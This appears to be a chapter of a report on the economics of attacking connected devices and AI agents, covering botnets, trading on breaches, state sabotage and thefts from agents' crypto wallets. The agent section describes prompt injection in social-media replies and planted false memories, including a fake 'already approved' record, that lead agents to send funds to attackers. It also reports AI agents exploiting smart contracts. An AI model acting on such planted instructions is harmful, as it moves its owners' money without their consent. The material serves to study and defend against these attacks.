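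Criminals may be trading on hacks as well. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, a 2019 paper by Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley, compared companies that were about to announce a breach with similar companies that had not been hacked, and found unusual levels of trading in the hacked companies' options before the announcements. This suggests that some traders knew about the breaches in advance. They could have been the hackers, employees of the hacked companies, or people either group had tipped off. In 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide openly offered traders advance notice of its victims so that they could short the shares, though it is unclear whether anyone accepted.

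A short seller's profit depends on how much money they can stake. If the share price fell 5%, as St. Jude's did, a $10 million position would make $500,000 before costs, while a hacker with $20,000 would make $1,000. Options can multiply the gain, but they can expire worthless if the news comes late or barely moves the share price.

Waymo would be a poor target for an attacker who planned to profit by shorting the stock, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns so much from other businesses that losing a few days of robotaxi fares would hardly affect the share price. Smaller listed companies that depend on self-driving vehicles, such as Pony.ai and WeRide, are more exposed. Their shares might fall most after a frightening incident that led a regulator to suspend the service. A short seller gains from publicity and so has a reason to make the attack look as dangerous as possible, whereas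 an extortionist may prefer to keep it quiet so that the company can pay discreetly.

Such a trader would also be easier to trace than a gang paid in cryptocurrency, because brokers must identify their customers and investigators could look for unusual bets placed shortly before the attack. No one is publicly known to have hacked a robotaxi company to profit from its shares. The evidence for taking the threat seriously comes from St. Jude, where the flaws were in medical devices, and from Mitts and Talley's trading patterns, which concern corporate breaches rather than stopped vehicles.

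## Using hijacked devices for their network connection and data

Some attackers hijack a machine without caring what it does. A TV streaming box, for example, has an internet connection, a processor and sometimes data about its owner, and an attacker can make money from any of these while the box keeps playing films. Each box may bring in only a few cents a month, so attackers take over huge numbers of them and run them as a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker.

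A device's price hardly matters to someone who only wants to relay internet traffic through it. A $40 TV box is worth about as much to them as a $50,000 delivery robot with an equally fast connection.

### Taking over devices in bulk

The simplest method is to scan the internet for devices that still have their factory passwords. BB Tech Tools' *Two Truths and a Lie* (2026), a training exercise, describes how the Mirai botnet did this in 2016. Infected devices searched for others that accepted logins through Telnet, an old remote-control service, and tried about 60 factory username and password pairs. When one worked, a separate program installed the malware, and that device started scanning too. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

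The method still works ten years later. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet that spreads through weak Telnet passwords and old router flaws, including one from 2018. The botnet is small, with about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September.

Other attackers get their malware onto devices before anyone buys them, so the customer pays for the hardware, the electricity and the internet connection. Falé's *The Fuyao Enterprise* describes a related weakness in cheap Android TV boxes. The boxes left the factory with a remote-control feature that could be operated through a particular web domain, and the domain's registration had expired. Anyone who registered it could have gained full access to more than 400,000 devices for the price of a domain name. Falé's team at the security company Bitsight registered the domain before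 a criminal could.

Kimwolf, a botnet that grew rapidly in late 2025, spread through residential proxies, which are services that relay a customer's internet traffic through somebody's home device so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. A home router normally blocks uninvited connections from outside, but the proxy software was already running inside the home network. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the blog of investigative journalist Brian Krebs, Kimwolf's operators used one large proxy service, IPIDEA, to send commands into these networks. Many TV boxes there had a factory testing mode switched on and accepted the commands without a password. After one takedown, the botnet grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

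### What a hijacked device earns

The oldest product is the traffic flood, in which thousands of devices send so much data to a website that real visitors can't reach it. Customers order floods to silence critics, hurt competitors or extort money from the victims. In 2016 a ten-minute flood could cost as little as $6, according to *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017). *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) estimates from older case studies that a botnet of 30,000 devices could earn $26,000 a month this way.

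Selling proxy access now appears to be a steadier business. Websites often block traffic from data centres but allow it from household connections, so home devices are useful to people who test stolen passwords, fake clicks or copy websites in bulk. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that data collection for AI also adds to demand. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* found that 96.5% of the commands sent to Kimwolf's devices were for proxying and the rest were for flood attacks. It estimates the operators' income from one piece of proxy software at $88,200 a month, based on 1.8 million devices.

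In advertising fraud, the operator sets up websites that carry ads, has hijacked devices view and click the ads, and collects the advertisers' money. Falé studied Fuyao, a Chinese operation that disguises TV boxes as phones because advertisers pay more for clicks from phones. Hijacked devices can also mine cryptocurrency by doing calculations in return for newly created coins. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) estimates that 10,000 hijacked machines would earn at least $854 a day.

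Dividing these estimates by the number of devices, and counting 30 days to a month, gives very different incomes.

| Use | Income per device per month | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy access, one software supplier | $0.05 | QiAnXin XLab |
| Traffic floods | $0.87 | Putman and colleagues |
| Mining | $2.56 | *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* |
| Advertising fraud | $37.50 | Falé |

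None of these figures comes from a criminal's financial records. The proxy figure is probably too low because XLab took it from the software supplier's calculator, which assumed that only 70% of users would agree to share their connection. Hijackers don't need consent, and using every device would raise the figure to 7 cents. Kimwolf's operators also sold proxy access directly, at $1,400 a month for unlimited use. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* gives the price for smaller customers as "0.20 cents per GB", which may be a typo for 20 cents. A box that relayed 50 gigabytes a month would earn 10 cents at the lower price and $10 at the higher one.

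The advertising figure is more likely to be too high. Falé assumed ten clicks a day at 10 cents each, plus 25 cents a day for displaying ads, and did not measure what the operators received. If advertising networks rejected 35% of this activity and filled 70% of the available slots, the income would fall to about $17 a month. The mining estimate appears to describe ordinary computers, and a security camera would earn much less.

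Earning even a few cents per device can be profitable because each additional device costs so little to infect. Putman and colleagues used an average price of 9.35 cents per infection, paid to a specialist who spreads malware for others. They calculated that the flood business would make almost $20,000 a month, or about 67 cents per device, after the costs of hosting, payment fees and reinfecting every device. If a programmer instead spent ten minutes breaking into each device by hand, each break-in would cost about $10 at the $59 an hour that Putman and colleagues assumed for a developer's time. The device would then need to spend more than 11 months in the flood business to pay back that cost.

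An attacker loses even less from failed attempts here than in the payment account example. A botnet operator can use a scanner to try a thousand devices, get into only one, and lose almost nothing, so the operator can rely on owners who never changed a password.

### From Mirai to Kimwolf

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai grew to a peak of 600,000 infections. Its floods of traffic temporarily crippled the French hosting company OVH, the internet company Dyn and Krebs's blog. OVH reported an attack of more than a terabit (a trillion bits) per second, the largest on public record at the time according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The devices responsible were mostly things like home routers and security cameras.

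The motive for using Mirai was petty at first. Plushcap's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a summary of Cloudflare's account, traces its earliest use to "gamer wars". Three young Americans pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating it. They received five years' probation and community service after helping the FBI with other cases. Two of them also admitted running an advertising fraud botnet of more than 100,000 devices, so they had already moved towards a less conspicuous way of making money.

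Mirai's source code had leaked by then, and criminals still use it. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that Evooo1Bot, which appeared in 2026, is based on Mirai but turns devices into long-term proxies.

BadBox 2.0 was much larger than Mirai. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that criminals infected more than 10 million devices with preinstalled malware and used them for advertising fraud and other crimes. HUMAN Security found that the criminals also sold access to the devices as proxies. Qurium (2026) describes BadBox as a marketplace in which some groups supplied the preinstalled software, others found ways to make money from it, and others ran the proxies. Google sued 25 unidentified people in July 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Google and the FBI were still looking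 for those responsible the following January, when Kimwolf's operators were showing off a screenshot that suggested they had broken into BadBox's control panel.

The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets produced far bigger floods of traffic. XLab estimated Kimwolf's capacity at close to 30 terabits per second, about 30 times the size of the attack on OVH. XLab believes the same group ran both botnets, but Krebs wrote in January that Aisuru's operators appeared to be different people from Kimwolf's. Synthient estimated that Kimwolf included more than 2 million devices, most of them TV boxes. Such counts are rough because the internet addresses of home connections change. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week for those devices.

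Kimwolf's operators did not always seem to be trying to maximise their income. Over three days in November 2025 they issued 1.7 billion flood commands against addresses all over the internet, with no obvious purpose. XLab suspected they were showing off. Unknown parties took down the botnet's control domains at least three times. The number of active devices XLab could see each day dropped from 1.83 million to about 200,000, partly because the operators had moved to new control servers.

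In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) put their combined size at more than three million devices. CyberScoop reported that some of their attacks had come with extortion demands. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of running Kimwolf. He faces up to ten years in prison if an American court convicts him, according to CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada*.

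Police have since targeted the proxy business itself. In July the FBI seized hundreds of web domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the Nasdaq-listed company Alarum Technologies. Security firms had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. In a single week in June, Google saw 316 hacker groups using connections it suspected were NetNut's. Alarum said it would cooperate with investigators. Google expected the seizure to hurt NetNut, but warned that proxy companies that lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)).

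Dutch police broke up an even larger botnet in 2026, with at least 17 million devices, and seized more than 200 servers (Daily Security Review, *Dutch Police Seize 200+ Servers in 17-Million-Device Botnet Takedown*). Police action seems to have reduced the number of floods without making them weaker. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) attributes the floods' growing intensity to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers.

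### Spying on owners and tormenting them

Fewer intruders break into devices to watch through their cameras or to frighten the people nearby. In late 2025 South Korean police announced four arrests over the hacking of about 120,000 internet-connected cameras, many of them in homes. One suspect had broken into about 63,000 cameras and sold sexual footage from them for 35 million won, or about $24,000. That is less than 40 cents per camera, though the crime harms its victims far more than using their devices as proxies would.

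In May 2024 intruders took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through one vacuum's speaker and used another to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. They are not known to have asked the owners for money. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused on other websites, although researchers had already found a way around the PIN that protected the camera.

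The Ecovacs intruders made the robots move and speak, which immediately revealed the hack. The Minnesota owner switched his robot off and put it in the garage, so a botnet operator could no longer have used it.

### Whether robots and cars suit the trade

Many robots and connected cars have hardware that botnet operators want, including faster processors than a TV box, several cameras and a mobile connection that works wherever they go. An operator earns money only while the device stays online and the owner suspects nothing. Fuyao's software relays traffic while the TV box is connected to a television and runs most of its advertising fraud when no television is connected. An operator who hijacked a delivery robot would have the same reason to let it deliver parcels normally.

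Mobile data could make the hijacking harder to hide. Home broadband usually costs the same however much the household uses, but a robot's owner may pay by the gigabyte. If data cost $2 per gigabyte, relaying 50 gigabytes a month through a robot would add $100 to its monthly bill, and a company with hundreds of robots would probably investigate.

Robot and vehicle fleets are also small compared with botnets. If an attacker hijacked all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars and each earned as much as the boxes in the table, the fleet would bring in $200 a month from the proxy software or $150,000 from advertising fraud. The attacker could make far more by demanding a ransom for the fleet, up to $1.4 million in the earlier example.

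The devices infected by the BadBox 2.0 botnet included car infotainment systems, according to TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet*. These systems run maps and music, so malware on one does not necessarily give an attacker control of the steering or brakes. There is no well-documented case of a botnet that includes robotaxis or delivery robots.

Industrial machines could end up in a botnet by accident, because scanners attack any device that responds. Evooo1Bot tries to exploit flaws in Mitsubishi Electric's remote terminal units, which connect industrial equipment to control centres, as well as flaws in ordinary routers (ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026)). Malware might disrupt a machine even if the attacker wanted to stay hidden. FlyLegit, for example, shuts down competing programs to keep a device's resources for itself,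 which could be dangerous if it shut down a robot's own software by mistake.

A botnet operator who noticed that a device was inside a factory could also sell that access. Ransomware gangs pay an average of $439 for such access, about as much as 42 years of traffic floods would bring in. The buyer might not care whether the factory's machines keep running.

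## Taking money from software agents that can spend it

Unlike a freight thief, someone who steals money from an AI agent's payment account doesn't have to find a buyer and can do it from another country. The thief may not need to break into anything either. AI agents act on written instructions, and many read text from strangers, so a few sentences placed where an agent will read them may be enough to redirect a payment.

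The thief's gain also depends on the kind of money. A bank can often freeze or reverse a suspicious transfer, but usually nobody can reverse a completed transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency. In the opening example, the thief kept the money from half of the accounts they got into. If the account held cryptocurrency and that share rose to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise from 20% to 36% and the net gain from $900 to $1,700.

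Agents that spend cryptocurrency are becoming easier to set up. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a kit that lets AI agents make transactions on more than 25 blockchains, within rules that the user sets. ElizaOS is a popular free framework for building such agents. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, estimates that bots built with ElizaOS manage more than $25 million.

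### Stealing the account that instructs the agent

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets and had its own wallet. On 18 March 2025 an attacker reportedly got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent away 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The maintainer said that the theft did not result from manipulation of the agent, although The Block thought the incident might be a scam.

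If the maintainer's account is right, even a model that ignored every hostile message on the internet would have made the payment, because the order came through the channel its operators used. The attack was much like breaking into someone's online banking. Safeguards unrelated to AI, such as a second login step or a separate check on large transfers, might have prevented it.

### Hiding instructions in text the agent reads

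Prompt injection lets an attacker direct an AI agent without a password, by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. A shopping agent might find such instructions in a product review, and a trading agent might find them in a reply on social media.

Patlan and colleagues tried this on an ElizaOS agent connected to an account on the social network X and to a wallet on a test version of Ethereum, where the coins are worthless. In a reply on X, they asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account" and gave the attacker's address, and the agent sent the coins. They repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network and received real money, about $2 at the price implied by the AIXBT theft.

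ElizaOS kept the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, in a separate plug-in where the language model could not read or leak it. But the model could use the plug-in to make payments, so the attacker only had to influence the model. To stop this simple attack, the researchers marked text from X as data and instructed the model not to follow any orders in it.

An attacker can also profit without giving the agent any orders. Some trading agents use social media to judge which cryptocurrencies are becoming popular. Patlan and colleagues point out that someone could buy a little-known coin, praise it from dozens of fake accounts, and sell after the agents had decided to buy it and pushed up the price.

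### Planting false memories

ElizaOS saves conversations from different users and apps in one database and later feeds them back to the model, which helps the agent correct mistakes and remember what people want. An attacker who can edit the database can add a false record directly, but Patlan and colleagues found that an attacker without database access can also get the agent to save one.

They sent an agent a message on the chat service Discord. The message contained an invented conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked it on X to send some ether, the false record led it to send the ether to the attacker's address. This test also used worthless coins.

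The method resembles the freight thefts in which a criminal changes the delivery address after pickup. The attacker has to wait for the owner to pay someone, and gets only the amount the owner was sending. But because the owner expects the money to leave the wallet, the theft may go unnoticed until the intended recipient complains.

The researchers built simulated cryptocurrency tasks to measure how often these attacks work, and tested four AI models on them. They put the attacker's instructions either in data the agent looked up or in its memory, and counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for trading tasks under the standard instructions, with 390 attacks of each kind per model.

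| Model | Success of prompt injection | Success of false memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1% | 74% |

The newest of the four models resisted almost every prompt injection but still acted on about three-quarters of the false memories. Patlan and colleagues think this is because a model gives more weight to its own history than to outside text. In their ElizaOS tests, no warning in the agent's instructions stopped a fraudulent request on X if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel.

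The false-memory rates overstate an attacker's overall chance of success, because each simulated attack began with the false record already in the agent's memory. If an attacker could plant a false record in a fifth of the agents they tried, and three-quarters of those agents acted on it, the attack would work 15% of the time. The models tested are also well over a year old. Training can help considerably. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on examples of such attacks, the success rate on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%.

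### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They used one of the company's AI tools to reach its engineers' computers, but they took the money out through conventional software.

Binance (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on its wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. A person familiar with the incident said the malicious version was in an advertisement that appeared above the real one in the search results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* (2026), a Reuters report. Binance noticed the problem, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the related credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

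In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. The engineer had video interviews with a fake personnel manager and the fake CEO of a nonexistent company, and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of the first engineer and another wallet developer. Nine days later they launched the theft from the wallet developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the first engineer.

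The hackers had gained access to an internal service that signs transactions, so they could bypass the normal withdrawal process. Five of Binance's hot wallets, which stay online so customers can withdraw money quickly, sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Other transfers followed, including one of 18,270 bitcoin.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the hackers had used the signing service to give their own program permission to move funds from one of the wallets. That permission was recorded on the Ethereum blockchain and did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system. No single key controlled the wallet, which is normally a safeguard, so Binance's engineers had to devise a special procedure to cancel the permission. The last transfer went through almost four hours after the first.

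The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied responsibility. According to Chainalysis figures cited by Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record), North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026, and the exchange Bitget said in October that North Korean hackers had taken more than $387 million from it. These thefts from cryptocurrency companies show how much effort attackers will put into reaching whatever can authorise a payment, but not how often anyone robs an AI agent.

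Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the hackers took, so even an irreversible transfer doesn't guarantee a successful cash-out. The thieves tried to move the money before it could be frozen. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen money to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of further freezes and presumably pay less because of it.

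The attack would have been very profitable even if the stolen funds had been sold to launderers at a large discount. If the launderers had paid half the value of the unfrozen $3.49 billion, the attackers would have received about $1.75 billion. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each of those and the successful attack had cost $1 million, the total would have been $58 million, about 3% of that amount.

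The AI tool's role is easy to exaggerate. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that it was the only new element. He says the tampered installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". He thinks companies have worried about what hackers can do with AI, but much less about what hackers can do with the companies' own AI tools.

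Segal's argument fits the published timeline. The AI tool helped the hackers get from one computer to others, and there is no sign that an AI agent with a wallet decided to send the money. Hackers this well prepared might have reached those computers another way, perhaps more slowly. If the tool could have signed transactions itself, the hackers might not have needed to reach the other computers.

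Some details may still change. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, said the attack might have involved one engineer's laptop, but investigators later found other points of entry. The hackers destroyed many of their tools and traces as they went. Binance has since hired Mandiant and two other security firms to review its procedures (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

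### Using AI agents to rob smart contracts

AI agents can also steal money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. If the code contains a mistake, anyone who finds it may be able to withdraw other people's money. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

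In December 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published a study of how well AI agents could carry out such thefts under human direction. The researchers collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They ran the agents on isolated copies of the blockchains, so they could measure in dollars how much the agents stole without anyone losing money.

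Because a model might have remembered an old attack from its training data, the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that the agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, reproduced 19 of 34 such attacks. The simulated thefts totaled $4.6 million. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* quotes the researchers calling this sum a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm such abilities could cause.

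That test used contracts known to have an exploitable flaw, but a real thief would have to search for one. In a second experiment, agents examined 2,849 recent contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports the results for GPT-5.

| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
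| Cost of running the model | $3,476 |
| Net gain | $218 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Net gain per flaw found | $109 |

The margin was so thin that the search would have lost about $1,600 if GPT-5 had missed one flaw of average value. The calculation leaves out the costs of laundering the money and any expected penalty, and another thief might have emptied the contracts first.

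Even a small fall in costs would greatly increase the profit, however. At half the price per contract, the same search would have made $1,956, nine times as much. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might find more flaws for the same money. An average based on two finds is also a poor guide to rare, very large payoffs such as the $120 million from Balancer, which would have paid for almost 100 million scans at $1.22 each.

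Low scanning costs also help defenders, because a contract's owner needs to check only one contract, while a thief has to scan many to find a flaw. At the study's prices, the thief spent $1,738 per flaw, and the owner could have run the same scan for $1.22 before putting any money in the contract. One scan may miss a flaw, but an owner could run a hundred for $122.

### Limits, delays and approval

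A spending limit caps how much a thief can take, as in the opening example, while a delay gives the owner time to cancel a payment. In the earlier example of the $5,000 cryptocurrency wallet, a theft has a 36% chance of success, and the cost of the attack and the expected penalty total $100. A limit might let the agent spend only $500 before the owner reviews its payments, or a one-day delay might let the owner catch 80% of fraudulent transfers.

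| Protection | Extractable value | Chance of success | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 36% | $1,700 |
| $500 limit | $500 | 36% | $80 |
| One-day delay | $5,000 | 7.2% | $260 |
| Both | $500 | 7.2% | −$64 |

Reviewing an agent's spending matters as much as limiting it. If the agent could spend $500 a day and nobody checked its account, a thief could empty a $5,000 wallet in ten days. Delaying payments also helps only if somebody reads the alerts.

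Each measure restricts what the agent can do for its owner. A $500 limit would make it hard to book a family holiday. A one-day delay would hardly matter for an agent that pays monthly invoices, but it would make a trading agent almost useless, because prices could move before its orders went through.

Another option is to let the agent pay only addresses on an approved list. This would have blocked the transfers to strangers in the ElizaOS tests. Patlan and colleagues point out that it would inconvenience people who often pay new recipients, and that an attacker might be able to add an address to the list. The list also wouldn't stop an agent from using an approved exchange to buy a coin that fake accounts had promoted.

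These rules are safest in the software that makes the payment. Patlan and colleagues tried putting one in the model's instructions, which told it to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table compares those instructions with the standard ones on the 78 trading tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack, standard instructions | Tasks completed with confirmation rule | Success of false memories with confirmation rule |
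|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 2 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 18 | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74 | 61 | 36% |

The rule roughly halved the success rate of false-memory attacks, but at least a third still worked on each model. One false record in the wider benchmark said that the user had already approved the action and no confirmation was needed. A message sent directly from the payment software to the owner's phone would be harder to get around, because the agent could not skip it.

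The rule also stopped three of the four models from completing most of their legitimate tasks. The benchmark appears to have had no simulated user to answer the requests for confirmation, so the models would probably have completed more tasks if a person had replied promptly. But many people use agents so that they don't have to be present to answer such requests.

Approving every payment can cost more than the thefts it prevents. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a day, each takes a minute to check, and the owner's time is worth $30 an hour. Checking them all would cost $3,650 a year. If the owner had a 5% chance each year of losing the full $5,000, the checks could save $250 a year at most. If two payments a week were above $500, checking only those would cost about $52 a year. A thief could get around that rule by making several smaller payments, so the owner would also need a limit on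 the total.

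## Sabotage, spying, protest and mischief

A government that stops a rival's buses doesn't expect to make money from it, and neither do protesters or pranksters. Since they have no proceeds to collect, p in the net-gain formula becomes just the chance that the attack works, and G is what the result is worth to whoever ordered it.

### What a state has to lose

A state can spend more on an attack than any criminal could recover, and its hackers rarely fear arrest. But the victim may work out who was responsible and respond with sanctions, a cyberattack of its own or military force. An attack also tends to reveal how the hackers got in, and once the victim has shut them out, the state can't use that access again. For a state, the formula looks more like this:

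**net gain = pG − C − eR − L**

Here e is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, R is the cost of the retaliation, and L is what the lost access would have been worth later.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a state has secret access to the system that controls a rival's city buses, and that a command to stop them is sure to work. In peacetime, a day without buses is worth $10 million to the attacker. There is a 40% chance of exposure, which would bring retaliation costing the attacker $15 million. The expected cost is therefore $6 million, and the attack's net value is $4 million. In a war, the same stoppage would be worth $200 million, and exposure would hardly matter because the two countries would already be fighting. If there is a 10% chance of war in the next few years, and a 50% chance that the access still works by then, saving it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million,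 or $10 million. Attacking now would leave the state $6 million worse off than waiting.

Better security could reverse that decision. If regular checks cut the chance that the access survives from 50% to 10%, waiting would be worth only $2 million, and the state would do better to attack at once. The checks would still make the buses a less attractive target, because the value of access would fall from $10 million to $4 million, and the state might never pay to break in.

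States also have a limited supply of exploits that nobody else knows about. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI models, points out that a state may not want to waste one on a low-priority target. An exploit that could give access to a rival's military network is probably too valuable to use on a delivery robot.

### Destroying equipment

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of a state using software to destroy machines. It infected the controllers of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and changed the centrifuges' speeds until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. Common estimates put the number destroyed at about 1,000. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially admitted it.

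The attackers made no money from the operation, and they used several previously unknown flaws in Windows that they could have sold for a lot. Their gain was a delay to Iran's nuclear programme without an air strike. The false readings gave the operators reason to blame faulty equipment, which made exposure less likely and helped the attackers keep their access for longer.

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. The hackers disrupted communications with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity and the plant's customers kept their heating.

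The investigators later found that the hackers had attacked a second heat and power plant that month. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a route into the plant through a private gateway on a mobile network, which nobody had seen attackers use before. Companies use such gateways to reach remote equipment, and vehicle fleets can use them too.

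CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. If that is right, they were the group's first publicly described destructive attacks, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, which Security Affairs identifies as Sandworm, also linked to Russia. The disagreement does little to protect Russia from retaliation, because a government that wants to impose sanctions needs to know only which country attacked it, not which agency.

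### From slogans to safety systems

In November 2023 an Iranian group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began attacking industrial controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. These small computers run pumps, valves and other machinery without a person approving each step. The hackers displayed a message on the devices' screens that called Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. At one water authority in Pennsylvania, staff switched to manual operation and customers still got their water.

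*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, counts at least 75 compromised devices in that campaign and links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A small American water utility has little military value, so the attackers probably gained mainly from the publicity. The group's invented name let it claim credit without Iran's government having to do so.

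Attacks since March 2026 have been more dangerous. The FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies found that hackers linked to Iran had disrupted controllers in American government, water and energy organisations, causing financial losses in a few cases. The hackers disabled alarms and emergency shutdown functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting its operators. At one organisation, they left the normal program running but overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits.

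The agencies think the campaign escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. In the formula, a conflict raises G and reduces the extra retaliation that an attack would bring. The hackers also needed few resources. They rented servers and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to badly configured controllers reachable from the internet, so they didn't have to use up a rare exploit.

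### Access held for later

In February 2024 the United States and its allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The American agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. The agencies inferred this motive, since the group had not carried out the disruption. China denied involvement.

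Spies can also use their access repeatedly without giving it up. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, describes how a group it calls RedMike broke into selected telecommunications networks and stayed quietly to gather intelligence. L is small here, since reading messages reveals much less than cutting off the phones. But the same access could be useful for sabotage later, so a victim who finds an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder planned to spy or to sabotage.

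On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI neither named the agencies attacked nor identified those responsible. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tools automate every stage from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. Stolen data could serve spies, extortionists or saboteurs, and published accounts of the warning do not describe hackers taking over machinery. The warning is better evidence that attacks on these organisations are becoming easier to carry out than that states are about to stop their machines.

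### Suspicion of suppliers

A manufacturer that can update its vehicles remotely already has access to them. Governments worry that a foreign state could order the manufacturer to misuse its access, or secretly take control of that access.

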